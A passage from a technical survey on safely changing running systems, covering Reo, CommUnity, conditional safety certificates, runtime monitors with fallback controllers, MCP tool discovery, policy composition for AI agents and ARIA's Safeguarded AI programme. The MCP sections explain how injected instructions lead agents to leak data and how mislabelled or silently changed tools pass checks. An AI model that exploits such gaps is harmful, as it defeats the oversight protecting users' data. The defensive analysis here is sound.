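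The number of empty buffers should always equal the number of active workers, so that every resource in use has a buffer to return to. At first, Krause and colleagues could not verify this, because the rule for adding a worker did not say whether the new worker was active, and adding an active one would break the equality. They changed the rule so that new workers start inactive, and they allowed only inactive workers to be deleted.

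They also wrote rules for starting and stopping workers, which let a model checker examine the system's normal operation and its reconfiguration together. Because the rules can keep adding workers, the system has infinitely many states. They therefore limited it to 10 workers and 10 buffers, which left about 470 states and 12,000 transitions, and the equality held in all of them.

For this property, we can remove the limit by looking at each rule.

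| Rule | Change in empty buffers | Change in active workers |
|---|---|---|
| Add or delete an inactive worker | 0 | 0 |
| Add or delete a full buffer | 0 | 0 |
| Start a worker | +1 | +1 |
| Stop a worker | −1 | −1 |

The system starts with one inactive worker and one full buffer, so both numbers are 0. Every rule changes them by the same amount, so they stay equal however many workers and buffers the system gains. The equality is a certificate for the changing system, just as a condition on states can be a certificate for a fixed machine.

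The model checker also showed that adding a resource is not always possible. The rule for adding one requires a buffer that already contains a resource, so it does not apply when a worker is using the only one. A set of rules can thus preserve every invariant and still prevent a change the system needs.

To change a running connector, the software suspends the connector's ports, applies the rule and then resumes them. The programs at either end do not have to cooperate. Restoring the connector's state can be harder. One version of the software compiles all the channels into a single state machine, and after a change the new machine's states may not clearly correspond to the old ones. According to Krause and colleagues, the best approximation is to restore the states of the unchanged channels and start the new channels in their default states. A distributed version avoids the problem because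 the connector's state is already spread over its parts.

In a distributed system, the local changes have to be coordinated. Krause, Arbab and de Vink (2008), in *Reconfiguration Distributed Reo Connectors*, adapt double pushouts to synchronise them. *Validating Reconfigurations of Reo Circuits* describes a banking system that starts reconfiguring automatically when its buffers reach certain levels of congestion.

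### Wiring that depends on the state

Graph rewriting uses separate rules to change the wiring. In the *mode-dependent networks* of Spivak and Tan (2015), in *Nesting of dynamical systems and mode-dependent networks*, the components' states determine the wiring directly. Each state *s* has a mode *q*(*s*), and each mode *m* has its own wiring, with an outward function *w*ₘ and an inward function *w*♯ₘ. If *v* and *u* are the components' combined output and update functions, then in a state *s* with mode *m* = *q*(*s*) and outside input *a*, the whole system has

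output *w*ₘ(*v*(*s*)) and next state *u*(*s*, *w*♯ₘ(*v*(*s*), *a*)).

The next state may have a different mode and therefore different wiring. A component's interface can also change. In Spivak and Tan's model of the eye, for example, a nerve cell that has just fired temporarily stops receiving light signals.

Spivak and Tan prove that these networks, like fixed wiring diagrams, respect nesting even while the wiring changes. Their proof shows that the description is consistent, but not that the system is safe.

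A small extension of the composition rule for contracts guarantees safety when the wiring changes between modes, provided that every mode's wiring satisfies the two implications for a certified wiring. The argument for the rule then applies at every step, whichever wiring the current mode selects. For example, a planner might send its commands directly to the vehicle in one mode and through a booster limited to 10 in another. Both wirings satisfy the two implications, so the speed stays within 10 however often the planner switches.

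Twenty components with two modes each have 2²⁰ joint modes, more than a million, so the check is practical only if each connection depends on only a few components. The designers also have to describe all the modes in advance. They can include a component that has not joined yet by giving it a mode with no inputs or outputs, but they must already know how it will behave once it joins.

*Dynamic Operads, Dynamic Categories* (2022), by Shapiro and Spivak, takes up change in operads themselves, with deep learning and prediction markets as its applications.

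### When it is safe to add a component

When the new component was not part of the original design, the argument for safety relies on five conditions:

1. Engineers have proved the contracts of the existing components.
2. The new component's contract is known and true.
3. The new wiring passes its check before the component becomes active.
4. At the hand-over, the state of the system satisfies every invariant.
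5. The components interact only through their interfaces.

The fourth condition ensures that the changed system starts in a safe state. The first three let us apply the composition rule, so every step leads to another safe state as long as the outside inputs are acceptable. The fifth ensures that the model includes every interaction between the real components. The change must also happen between two steps, so that no component runs with only part of the new wiring.

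Engineers might add a booster that multiplies the planner's command *c* by 1.2. The booster stores a value *b*, which is also its output, and updates it to *b*′ = 1.2*c*. Because *c* is at most 10, the booster can guarantee that *b* is at most 12. The vehicle's input is now *m* = *b*, but the vehicle assumes that *m* is at most 10, so the wiring check fails. If engineers activated the booster anyway, a vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second could receive a command of 12, and its next speed would be 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 12 = 11.

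If the engineers limit the booster's value, so that *b*′ is the smaller of 1.2*c* and 10, the booster guarantees an output of at most 10 and the wiring check succeeds. The proofs about the planner and the vehicle remain valid. The engineers only have to prove the booster's contract, check its two connections and choose a safe starting value. The display still receives the speed from the vehicle, so its connection needs no new check. In a system with hundreds of components, the work depends on how many connections change, not on the size of the system.

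The starting value matters as much as the limit. Suppose the limited booster replaces the first one and starts from the old booster's stored value of 12, while the planner's command stays at 10.

| Step | Booster's output | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 11 |
| 2 | 10 | 10.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 10.25 |

The new booster never computes a value above 10, but the speed stays above the limit at every later step. Starting the booster at 10 or below would have prevented this.

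### How the conditions can fail

The proofs about the existing components may already be out of date if a technician has modified the vehicle's software since they were written. Engineers therefore need a reliable record of which version of each component is running.

A supplier's contract for a new component can be false. The limited and unlimited boosters both receive one number and output another, so nobody can tell them apart by their ports. If the supplier delivers the unlimited booster with the limited booster's contract, the wiring check passes even though the vehicle can reach 11. A component with an unknown contract is harder to deal with than one with a false contract.

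A correct wiring check can become outdated before the change takes effect. Suppose the current planner sends commands of at most 5. One team checks a booster that doubles them to at most 10. Another team checks a new planner that sends commands of up to 10 directly to the vehicle. Each change is safe in the current system, but together they could send 20. Wermelinger and Fiadeiro describe a similar conflict, in which two rules that are each correct alone can together connect outputs that must stay separate. Their system therefore rejects any change that would not produce a valid architecture. A contract check must likewise use the architecture that exists when the new component becomes active.

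Hand-over can fail even when engineers copy every value correctly. In Wermelinger and colleagues' bank example, an overdrawn salary account that is turned back into a normal account may start with a balance of −500. A normal account that starts at zero or above can never reach that balance, because the customer cannot withdraw more than it contains. A proof that normal accounts never go below zero would therefore fail at the moment of the change. The bank could wait until the customer has repaid the overdraft before converting the account, or it could prove a weaker property, for example that no withdrawal makes the balance negative.

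Some invariants also involve several components, so checking a new component's state by itself is not enough. In the Reo example, an active worker is in an ordinary state, but adding one without a matching empty buffer means the number of active workers no longer equals the number of empty buffers.

The interface condition excludes undeclared interactions, such as competition for a battery or a processor. A new component can cause such interactions before it becomes active, because loading its program uses memory and processor time. Any partitioning of these resources has to apply from the start of loading.

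Together, the five conditions guarantee only properties that a system preserves by moving from one safe state to the next. Stability needs a further condition. Suppose a Lyapunov function halves every minute in each architecture, but each change of architecture can triple its value. With one change a minute, the value can grow by 50% every minute, so the system may never settle even though each architecture is stable. Engineers then have to limit how often the system changes or how much each change disturbs it.

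The conditions also allow forbidden influence. A booster that always outputs 0 satisfies the limited booster's contract but stops the vehicle. One way to rule out such influence is to trace the connections. If no path leads from an untrusted component to the vehicle, and components interact only through their interfaces, then that component cannot affect the vehicle. This check is stricter than necessary, because a component with a path to the vehicle may still have no effect on it. It also needs repeating after every change, because a new connection can complete a path between two unchanged components.

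### Checking changes in time

If designers know the sequence of changes in advance, they can check it before the system runs. *Using Model-Checking Techniques for Component-Based Systems with Reconfigurations* (Hufflen, 2015) does this for finite sequences and for sequences that end in a repeating cycle. In one example, a web server gains a cache, then repeatedly increases the cache's memory and adds and then removes a file server. Hufflen's program represents the sequence as a finite state machine and can check, for example, whether the cache stays connected to the component that uses it. The machine returns to the same state after each cycle even though the real server's cache has more memory each time. Hufflen therefore warns that the method may not establish properties that depend on such quantities.

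In *Dynamic reconfiguration of component-based systems described by propositional configuration logic*, Rahonis and Soula (2023) describe the permitted architecture with a logical formula. They report that, if the number of components is limited, an algorithm can decide whether an infinite sequence of changes satisfies the formula from some point onwards. This property is weaker than the one guaranteed by the theorem for CommUnity, under which the architecture is permitted after every change, because it allows violations before that point. They call the paper a work in progress, and their logic cannot yet describe some common architectures, such as rings.

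Unplanned changes have to fit in with whatever the system is doing. In *On the free, safe, and timely execution of component-based systems*, Cano and García-Valls (2015) study systems whose components must each finish their work by a deadline. They assign all changes to a management task that runs at fixed intervals. This task has the highest priority, because a component that interrupted its own replacement could resume in a corrupted state.

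Let component *i* need at most *C*ᵢ milliseconds of processor time once every *T*ᵢ milliseconds, and let *C* and *T* be the corresponding numbers for the management task. The component's longest response time *R*ᵢ is the smallest solution of

*R*ᵢ = *C*ᵢ + (the sum of ⌈*R*ᵢ/*T*ⱼ⌉*C*ⱼ over all components *j* with higher priority) + ⌈*R*ᵢ/*T*⌉*C*.

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up, so each term counts how often another task can interrupt component *i*. The system accepts a new kind of change only if every component still meets its deadline.

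For example, suppose a sensor program needs 2 milliseconds in every 10, and a controller with lower priority needs 6 in every 20. Each must finish before its next turn begins. If the management task runs once every 100 milliseconds and takes 5, the sensor program finishes within 2 + 5 = 7 milliseconds and the controller within 6 + 2 × 2 + 5 = 15, so both meet their deadlines. If a change takes 9 milliseconds, the sensor program may take 11 milliseconds to finish, so the system rejects the change.

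This test covers the time it takes to make a change, not the time to prove the change safe. A proof could run in the background beforehand, as long as the architecture does not change in the meantime. Checking the state at the hand-over has to wait until the last moment, so it must fit into the management task's few milliseconds. Comparing the booster's stored value with 10 is quick, but checking an invariant that relates thousands of components may not be.

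Lanoix and Kouchnarenko (2014), in *Component Substitution through Dynamic Reconfigurations*, ask when one component can replace another in a system that continues to change. In their web server example, a group of components that includes a logger replaces the component that handles requests. This makes new changes possible, such as removing the logger. The new changes must not stop the system where the original system could have continued, and they must not go on forever without letting any of the old changes happen.

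The system may have infinitely many states, so no algorithm can decide in every case whether a replacement meets these requirements. Lanoix and Kouchnarenko therefore propose a procedure that follows the changes as they happen. It can detect some violations after finitely many changes, but it may never confirm that a replacement is correct.

The difficulty extends beyond their definition. A booster could run another program in the background and send a command of 12 only if that program stops. The booster would be safe exactly when the program runs forever, and no algorithm can decide this for every program. Contracts make the task easier by requiring the supplier to provide a certificate with the component. For simple conditions such as the vehicle's, a computer can check a certificate quickly even if finding it took months. A supplier who cannot find one has to withdraw the component, even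 if it is safe.

Lanoix and Kouchnarenko simplify the problem by assuming that components with the same interface have the same internal behaviour. This assumption does not hold for the two boosters, which have the same inputs and outputs even though only one keeps the vehicle within its speed limit.

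## Admitting AI agents and tools that were not verified beforehand

The argument for adding a component to a running system assumed that the component's contract was known and true. That assumption often fails when an AI agent finds a new tool in the middle of a task. The tool may have no contract, one that only its supplier has vouched for, or one that was true of an earlier version.

### Discovering tools during operation

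The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting language models to tools. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in November 2024, and a foundation within the Linux Foundation now governs it. In July 2026, the project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

A supplier offers tools through a program called a server, and the application that runs the model connects to the server through a client. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the official specification, describes the exchange:

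1. The client asks for a list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a *schema*, which fixes the form of the inputs.
2. The model selects a tool, using the descriptions and the user's request.
3. The client calls the tool with the arguments that the model produced, and the application passes the result back to the model.

A server can change its list of tools at any time. In an example for the Model Context Protocol's Python SDK, a running server adds a reporting tool and notifies its subscribers, which then fetch the list again. An agent can therefore call a tool that did not exist when engineers last examined the system.

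The client may also miss a change, because the specification recommends these notifications but does not require them, and only clients that subscribe receive them. A client may keep a copy of the list for as long as the server suggests (five minutes in the specification's example). A safety check based on that copy may therefore apply to a tool that the supplier has already replaced.

Mistakes matter more as tools become able to change things. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) cites a study of about 177,000 MCP tools, in which the share that could modify something outside the agent rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

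### Declared and actual behaviour

A supplier can also publish a schema for a tool's output. For example, the schema for a weather tool may specify the temperature as a number and the conditions as text, and the client can check each result against it. But a tool that returns 22.5 degrees and "partly cloudy" for every city passes the check. Like Liu's types for agent programs, the schema fixes the form of an answer but does not ensure that the answer is correct.

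Suppliers can add *annotations*, which are labels such as "read-only" or "able to destroy data", to a tool. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, clients should assume the riskier case when a label is missing. The specification also requires clients to distrust annotations unless they come from a server they already trust, because a supplier can label a tool read-only even though it deletes files, as the protocol's blog explained in March 2026. The blog recommends network controls or isolation for anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool cannot send data out.

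Accurate labels on individual tools do not describe the effects of combining them. The blog cites the software developer Simon Willison, who identified three capabilities that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. A language model cannot reliably distinguish its user's instructions from instructions that someone has placed in the content it reads. For this kind of theft, the three capabilities form a minimal unsafe set in Spera's sense. Users often combine tools from several suppliers in one session, so no single supplier knows whether all three capabilities are present.

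### Updates behind a fixed interface

Acharya and Gupta define *tool integrity* as the condition that a tool's definition at every call is identical to the one the user approved. The client can easily check this by computing a hash, a short fingerprint of the definition, when the user approves the tool and comparing it with a new hash before each call.

The comparison detects a changed description or schema, but not a change in the program behind them, which runs on the supplier's server. Acharya and Gupta point out that a supplier can alter this program without changing the description.

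Retraining a model can have the same effect without any bad intent. Suppose retraining changes the 0.5 to 1.5 in the small neural network that planned the vehicle's speed, so that its next command is

*N*(*s*) = max(0, *s* − 4) + 1.5 × max(0, 10 − *s*).

The network still takes one number and returns one number, so its interface is the same. Starting from rest, the vehicle now behaves as follows:

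| Step | Stored command | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 15 | 0 |
| 2 | 15 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 7.25 | 11.25 |

The speed exceeds the limit of 10 at the third step. For a network this small, an engineer could run the verifier again and find the fault before the update took effect.

For a language model, the engineer usually has to repeat measurements instead. Suppose a tool uses a language model to summarise customers' letters, and none of 740 test summaries contained a customer's name. If the test letters were typical, the engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.4% of summaries contain one. The provider then replaces the model with a version that includes a name in 2% of summaries, or about ten a day if the tool handles 500 letters a day. Because the tool still takes in text and returns text, the engineer has no reason to repeat the test unless the provider announces the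 change.

### Checking policies at admission

One response is to check every combination of tools before the agent may use it. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) describes such a method, developed at Microsoft. It cites a study of 20 open-source agent applications in which 302 of 365 confirmed vulnerabilities required more than one tool.

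In their method, each tool has a security policy, written by its developer or by the organisation's security team. A program combines the policies of all the tools in a session:

| Part of the policy | Combined value |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the data: Public, Internal, Confidential or Restricted | The highest |
| Level of each security control: allow, restrict or deny | The strictest |
| Whether data must stay inside the organisation | Yes, if any tool requires it |
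| Network zones in which the tool may run | Only those common to all the tools |
| Longest permitted session | The shortest |

Each policy also states whether the tool sends data out. The program rejects a set of tools if they share no common zone, or if one of them sends data out while another handles data that is Confidential or must stay inside. It also rejects a set whose data flow would violate a "deny"-level control.

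Adding a tool cannot loosen the combined policy, because a maximum cannot fall when a value is added, a minimum cannot rise, and the set of common zones cannot grow. A rejected set of tools therefore stays rejected no matter which tools are added. Each new tool still gives the agent another capability, so a tighter policy does not mean that the agent can do less harm.

The paper's operation for combining policies is a simple colimit, although the paper does not use category theory. The objects are policies, and there is an arrow from *P* to *Q* whenever *Q* is at least as strict as *P* in every part. The combined policy is at least as strict as each tool's own policy, and any other policy with this property is at least as strict as the combined one. This is the universal property of a colimit. Mathematicians call a colimit in an ordered set like this one a *join*.

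Because joins are associative, the program can store the combined policy and update it when a tool arrives. It must also store whether any earlier tool sends data out, which the paper's combined policy omits. Without this fact, the program could not determine whether to reject a new tool that handles Confidential data.

The update must use the combined policy, because comparing the new tool with each existing tool separately is not enough. In the paper's example, tool 1 may run in zones *A* and *B*, tool 2 in *B* and *C*, and tool 3 in *A* and *C*, so each pair of tools shares a zone but no zone allows all three.

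| Tools | Zones in common |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | *B* |
| 2 and 3 | *C* |
| 1 and 3 | *A* |
| 1, 2 and 3 | None |

Any two of the three tools can run together, but all three cannot. Once tools 1 and 2 are in the session, the combined policy permits only zone *B*, so the program rejects tool 3.

The method has two modes. In *clearance mode*, every tool needs clearance for the most sensitive data in the session, so all the tools must have the same sensitivity level. *Taint mode* drops this requirement but keeps the other checks. Chris Schneider and colleagues tried both modes on every combination in a catalogue of 16 policies covering 32 tools.

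| Combinations | Number | Blocked in clearance mode | Blocked in taint mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of policies | 120 | 95 (79.2%) | 51 (42.5%) |
| Triples of policies | 560 | 535 (95.5%) | 339 (60.5%) |

The paper acknowledges that these rates describe the catalogue. They would differ for an organisation with other tools. They also count each combination once, regardless of how often agents would need it.

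The catalogue does not test the three-zone problem either, because every blocked triple contains a blocked pair. In taint mode, for instance, the policies include a group of 12 and a separate group of 3 in which every pair is compatible. The first group contains 220 triples and the second contains 1, which together equal the 221 triples that the method allowed.

Taint mode has a second source of conflicts that checking tools in pairs misses, although the paper states that zones are the only one. The final check in taint mode rejects any set that combines a tool that sends data out, data above the Public level, and a "deny" on the control that governs the organisation's boundary. If three different tools supply these, and the data is only Internal, each pair passes but the three together fail. The program handles this case correctly because it checks the whole set.

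These restrictions make agents much less useful for ordinary work. In clearance mode, a coding agent with this catalogue cannot edit a file and update its to-do list in the same session, because editing is Confidential and planning is Internal. Taint mode allows that, but neither mode lets the agent read a file and search the web in one session. Chris Schneider and colleagues suggest splitting work into shorter sessions and refining policies that are too coarse. They argue that an organisation can undo an unnecessary block but not a leak.

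A second check runs during the session, recording the highest sensitivity of the data the agent has touched and ending the session before protected data can leave. The sensitivity labels come from a catalogue of the data, so this check can catch a tool that reads more sensitive material than its developer declared. In one of the paper's examples, the second check stops an agent that has queried employees' salaries and then tries to upload a file to the cloud. But under the paper's own catalogue, the first check would have blocked the combination of the database tool and the upload tool, so this session could not have started.

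The guarantee covers declared policies, so a tool that secretly sends data out still passes both checks if its policy classes it as internal. The paper warns that developers have an incentive to write permissive policies, and it recommends that a central security team set minimum levels and audit the results. Someone also has to review the policy whenever the tool changes.

### Certificates with conditions

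In other cases, independent experts can examine a component in advance, but nobody knows which other components it will meet. *Conditional safety certificates*, or ConSerts, are meant for this situation. Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp developed them at the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE. Schneider, Trapp and colleagues (2021), in *WAP*, a paper first published in 2015, describe certificates whose guarantees depend on two kinds of condition:

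- A *demand* is a safety requirement that another component has to guarantee.
- *Runtime evidence* is the result of a check during operation that returns true or false, such as whether the temperature is within a safe range.

Safety experts or an authorised body examine the argument for each guarantee before issuing the certificate. When components connect, software evaluates the conditions and works out which guarantees hold. Schneider and Trapp earlier showed how to turn the certificates into models that a machine can evaluate at runtime.

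Their example comes from farming, where an implement attached to a tractor can take over the tractor's speed and steering. Tractors, implements and other devices come from many manufacturers, so nobody can analyse every combination in advance. Suppose a baler's certificate contains two guarantees:

| The baler guarantees | It demands that the tractor | Runtime evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Safe automatic driving at up to 12 km/h | Stops within 1 second of a command | Nobody is close to the machine |
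| Safe automatic driving at up to 5 km/h | Stops within 2 seconds of a command | Nobody is close to the machine |

A tractor certified to stop within 1.5 seconds meets the 2-second demand but not the 1-second one, so the software permits automatic driving at up to 5 km/h. If a sensor detects someone nearby, neither guarantee holds and the driver has to take over. The evaluation is fast because the experts have already done the difficult part, and at run time the software only compares the stopping time with the two limits and reads a sensor.

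Runtime evidence is necessary because safe components can be unsafe in combination, as Daniel Schneider and colleagues note. Experts still have to foresee which joint conditions the software should test.

Fraunhofer IESE continues to develop the method. The institute's *Overture* introduces an open book on ConSerts for practitioners. *Safety Engineering Lifecycle with ConSerts*, also from the institute, describes a version for factories, where machines form groups and later reconfigure. Each machine's certificate is the basis for two models, one for composing the group and one for evaluating it.

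If the certificates are true and the sensors are accurate, the selected guarantee holds for the current combination of components. This relies on the experts who issued the certificates, and on each component still being the version they examined. The system performs worse when it has to accept a weaker guarantee, as the baler does at 5 km/h. A component without a certificate cannot meet any demand.

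That last restriction would exclude most AI tools. According to Acharya and Gupta, technical methods for certifying MCP tools remain undeveloped. A certificate for a hosted language model would also have to name a specific version and would lapse when the provider replaced that version.

### A monitor with a fallback controller

Engineers can also admit a component without trusting any claim about it, if something else can overrule it. A *monitor* checks each action the component proposes. If the action could lead to an unsafe state, the monitor switches control to a *fallback controller*, which is simple enough to verify.

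Suppose a vehicle is *d* metres from a stationary obstacle and approaching it at *s* metres per second. The brakes reduce the speed by 2 metres per second every second, so the vehicle needs *s*²/4 metres to stop. The certificate is the condition *d* ≥ *s*²/4. Once a second, the monitor calculates whether the condition would still hold after another second under the untrusted controller. In this example, the controller would keep the vehicle at 10 metres per second, and the vehicle needs 25 metres to stop from that speed.

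| Distance now | Distance after another second | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 40 metres | 30 metres | Continue, because 30 is at least 25 |
| 30 metres | 20 metres | Brake now, because 20 is less than 25 |

In the second case, the collision is still three seconds away, but after one more second the brakes could no longer prevent it. The vehicle brakes immediately and stops 5 metres short of the obstacle.

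The proof is by induction, like the one for a certified machine. If the condition holds now, either the monitor has checked that it will hold after the next step, or the vehicle brakes, which also preserves it. The proof does not depend on how the untrusted controller chooses its actions, so it remains valid when someone retrains or replaces that controller.

Engineers still have to trust the monitor, the sensors, the brakes and the model of the vehicle. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) requires the model to be accurate only for the recovery mode, which is braking in this example. The monitor also needs a limit on how far the vehicle can travel before the next check.

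Verifying the monitor alone does not establish that the whole system is safe. *Safe-ROS* (2025) describes a robot architecture in which a formally verified safety function watches an unverified control system and intervenes when necessary. The paper reports that this can prevent unsafe outcomes, but notes that it does not establish how the safety of the whole follows from the interaction between the two systems, and that the lack of compositional guarantees limits its claims. The induction for the braking vehicle covers this kind of interaction because its condition includes the vehicle's distance and speed.

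A fallback keeps the system safe by abandoning the task. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) models a robot that inspects a site for nuclear radiation. A safety wrapper forwards or suppresses the commands the robot receives. If the radiation dose exceeds a critical threshold, the robot halts and waits for someone to retrieve it, which ends the mission. *Planning to Stop* (2026) distinguishes a safe abort, which requires only an emergency brake, from arrival, which also requires the robot to complete its planned stop at the goal. A robot whose poor controller keeps triggering the fallback would be safe but useless. Halting must also be safe, as it is for a ground robot but not for an aircraft in flight.

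For an AI agent, the simplest fallback is to refuse a tool call or end the session. The monitor has to act before the call, because some actions, such as sending a message, can't be undone. Ending a session halfway can also cause problems, for example if the agent has booked a flight but not the hotel.

A monitor also cannot check some requirements exactly. Secrecy depends on comparing possible runs, and a monitor observes only the current one. It can instead enforce a stricter rule. The second Microsoft check, for example, blocks all outgoing tools after the agent has accessed protected data, so it also blocks messages that contain nothing secret.

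### Why a general proof is still missing

According to Acharya and Gupta, proving that a combination of individually secure MCP tools is secure is "an open theoretical challenge". They explain that existing methods for composing cryptographic protocols do not apply directly because MCP tools have natural-language interfaces and the models that use them are non-deterministic.

Acharya and Gupta's own framework, which they have not implemented, illustrates the difficulty. One of its properties limits an agent's permissions to those that its owner has granted and its active tools declare. An agent with permission to use both a reading tool and a sending tool satisfies this property and can still leak a record, although Acharya and Gupta say the property prevents harmful chains of tools. The framework also includes a policy that states, for each pair of tools, whether the second may follow the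 first, so it can forbid sending after reading. But if three tools are harmful only when all three are combined, the policy can block the combination only by forbidding a harmless pair.

Capucci and Myers's composition rule does not meet this challenge, because it requires true contracts and an unverified tool may not have one. Acharya and Gupta suggest that checking whether a tool still does what its description claims will probably require formal specifications, monitoring of its behaviour and *reproducible builds*, which let anyone confirm that a program comes from particular source code. Even then, a client would need evidence that the supplier's server is running that program.

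## What has been built and tested

Most of the methods described so far have at least been programmed and run on an example. The table compares the main ones with CatColab, a modelling tool that uses category theory, and HACMS, a US military research programme that verified the software of flying vehicles without category theory.

| Effort | What was proved | What was implemented | Tried on | Learned component | Parts added in operation |
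|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specware | Code meets its specification | Gluing of theories, code generation | Airliner equipment layout, card-key system | No | No |
| CommUnity | Every change gives a permitted architecture | Design language | Luggage carts, bank accounts | No | Yes |
| Reo | Empty buffers equal active workers, for up to 10 workers | Connectors that change while running | Workers sharing resources | No | Yes |
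| CompMDP | Success probabilities of joined processes | Model checker | Invented patrol, wholesale and network problems | No | No |
| Contracts for Moore machines | Certified parts and wiring give a certified whole | Nothing yet | Examples on paper | No | No |
| Gluing of learning tasks | How models of tasks combine | Training of reusable skills | Robot-arm tasks | Yes | No |
| λ_A | Agent programs respect their types | Checker for configuration files | 835 files from GitHub | Yes | No |
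| CatColab | No safety property | Shared modelling and simulation | Food chains, epidemics | No | No |
| HACMS | Operating system kernel meets its specification | Flight software | Quadcopter, crewed helicopter | No | No |

Two of these efforts involve learned components, but neither produced a proof about what the trained models do. CommUnity and Reo let components join a running system, but those components are ordinary programs whose behaviour the designers know. A large British programme has tried to combine category theory, proof and AI.

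### The aims of Safeguarded AI

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has run the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme since mid-2024. Under the original plan, people would write a specification and a *world model*, a mathematical description of a system and its surroundings. An AI system would propose a controller with a certificate that the controller satisfies the specification in that world model. A checking program, the "gatekeeper", would let the controller operate only if the certificate was valid.

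The plan needed a language for world models, specifications and certificates. In *Programme Discussion Report* (2024), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, argued that existing languages for simulating equipment could not adequately express probabilistic models of real systems, let alone proofs about neural controllers. Dalrymple hoped category theory would do for such models what relational algebra had done for databases since 1970.

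The report describes a two-day meeting of researchers in March 2024. They thought it most important to model probabilities known only to lie within certain bounds. This requires combining chance with unknown choices, which is difficult because the result can depend on which comes first. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, and a process we know nothing about picks heads or tails. If the process picks before the toss, the two match with probability 0.5. If it picks after seeing the coin, the probability can be anything from 0 to 1. A wiring diagram that puts the coin and the process side by side does not specify their order, so the rule for combining them must not depend on it. Researchers in the programme had recently found a mathematical structure with this property, and the meeting discussed how to extend it to learning from data.

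The participants also began to agree on how to organise the language. Systems and specifications would each form a double category, and a certificate would be a map relating a system's behaviours to those its specification allows.

### The change of plan

ARIA had intended to give a non-profit organisation £18 million to develop the machine learning that the plan required, but it cancelled this funding in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that such models would soon have many of the abilities the programme needed without its help, and that the programme should build better tools for them to use.

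The theoretical work changed too. *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a post by the mathematician John Baez on the blog Azimuth, describes many teams of category theorists, whose formalisms David Jaz Myers was supposed to integrate. Baez reported that all but a few teams had been separated from the main project, though they could continue their own research. He said the main project would consist of software for programming with categories, the double operadic theory of systems, and example applications. Baez was not involved and warned that his account might contain errors. In August 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* listed 15 of 22 theory projects as active and 7 as closed. These figures are compatible with his account, since a team could keep its funding without contributing to the main project.

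ARIA then dropped its planned second round of applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme had been based on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and events had proved this wrong. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced Dalrymple as director.

### The second programme thesis

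In May 2026, Ammann set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI*. The £18 million now goes to tools for modelling and verification. She also thought an early international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme aims to make society more resilient instead. The programme ends in late 2027.

Ammann describes its theoretical approach as a bet on "categorical and diagrammatic foundations". Engineers already have separate languages for differential equations, random processes, Petri nets and circuits, and choosing one would limit what the tools can verify. She argues that all these models are diagrams of objects related by rules, so a single underlying language can express and combine them. But Bakirtzis and colleagues' point about mixing kinds of system implies that this common form does not determine what happens when a circuit is combined with a random process.

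The plan also includes a database that accepts a change to a model only if it comes with a proof, and that rechecks only what the change affects. This would help with conflicting reconfigurations, such as the new booster and new planner, which were each safe alone but not together. Ordinary version-control software compares text, so it might merge the two changes without detecting the conflict. Ammann wants merging to work on the models themselves and to report which requirement a conflict violates, in this case the vehicle's limit on its input.

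AI agents would write most of the proofs, and a small program would check them. People would then focus on the specifications and assumptions, where a mistake could make a valid proof useless. Ammann acknowledges that how much AI can help still depends on how reliable and aligned the models are.

### Results up to December 2026

The cybersecurity work will test these ideas most directly. ARIA wants teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, using AI to attempt proofs that would otherwise be impractical. Each team will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack the finished systems. In early December 2026, ARIA still planned to announce the winners of the first cybersecurity call "in the coming months" (*Safeguarded AI*), so there were no attack results to judge.

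An earlier project studies pharmaceutical supply chains. ARIA reports that the team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of supply-chain processes. The team is now working with companies to build and test products. The project does not yet include a verified controller.

Baez had also reported that Myers, Libkind, Capucci and others were due to write a 300-page exposition of the whole approach by September 2026. Myers works at the UK branch of the Topos Institute, a research organisation for applied category theory. By 9 November, the institute had not announced the exposition on its blog, though it may have appeared elsewhere. Libkind and Myers's 2025 paper contains some of the ideas. In July 2026, Lambert and colleagues still described Myers's earlier book on systems theory as unpublished.

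Certificates for the double operadic theory are also unfinished. *Hyperdoctrines in DOTS* (Nachmany, August 2026) shows how to attach logical statements to systems, such as "there is a state that does not change". So far the construction covers *regular logic*, which has "and", "equals" and "there exists". Nachmany's next steps included extending it to stronger logics, working out certificates for particular Moore machines, and showing that each certificate holds exactly when the machine has the desired property.

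### CatColab and AlgebraicJulia

The Topos Institute's CatColab lets several people build a model together as a diagram. *CatColab v0.5* (2026) added composition of Petri nets, and *CatColab v0.6* (2026) added composition of stock-flow diagrams. Models compose by sharing variables. One example builds a food chain by joining two copies of the same predator-and-prey diagram at the rabbits, which eat grass in one copy and are eaten by foxes in the other.

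The June release also lets users write their own differential equations. One of its examples defines the sine and cosine functions by

d*s*/d*t* = *c* and d*c*/d*t* = −*s*.

CatColab can simulate these equations for a limited time, while a certificate covers all times. The rate of change of *s*² + *c*² is 2*sc* − 2*cs* = 0, so if *s* starts at 0 and *c* at 1, the sum stays at 1 and *s* never exceeds 1.

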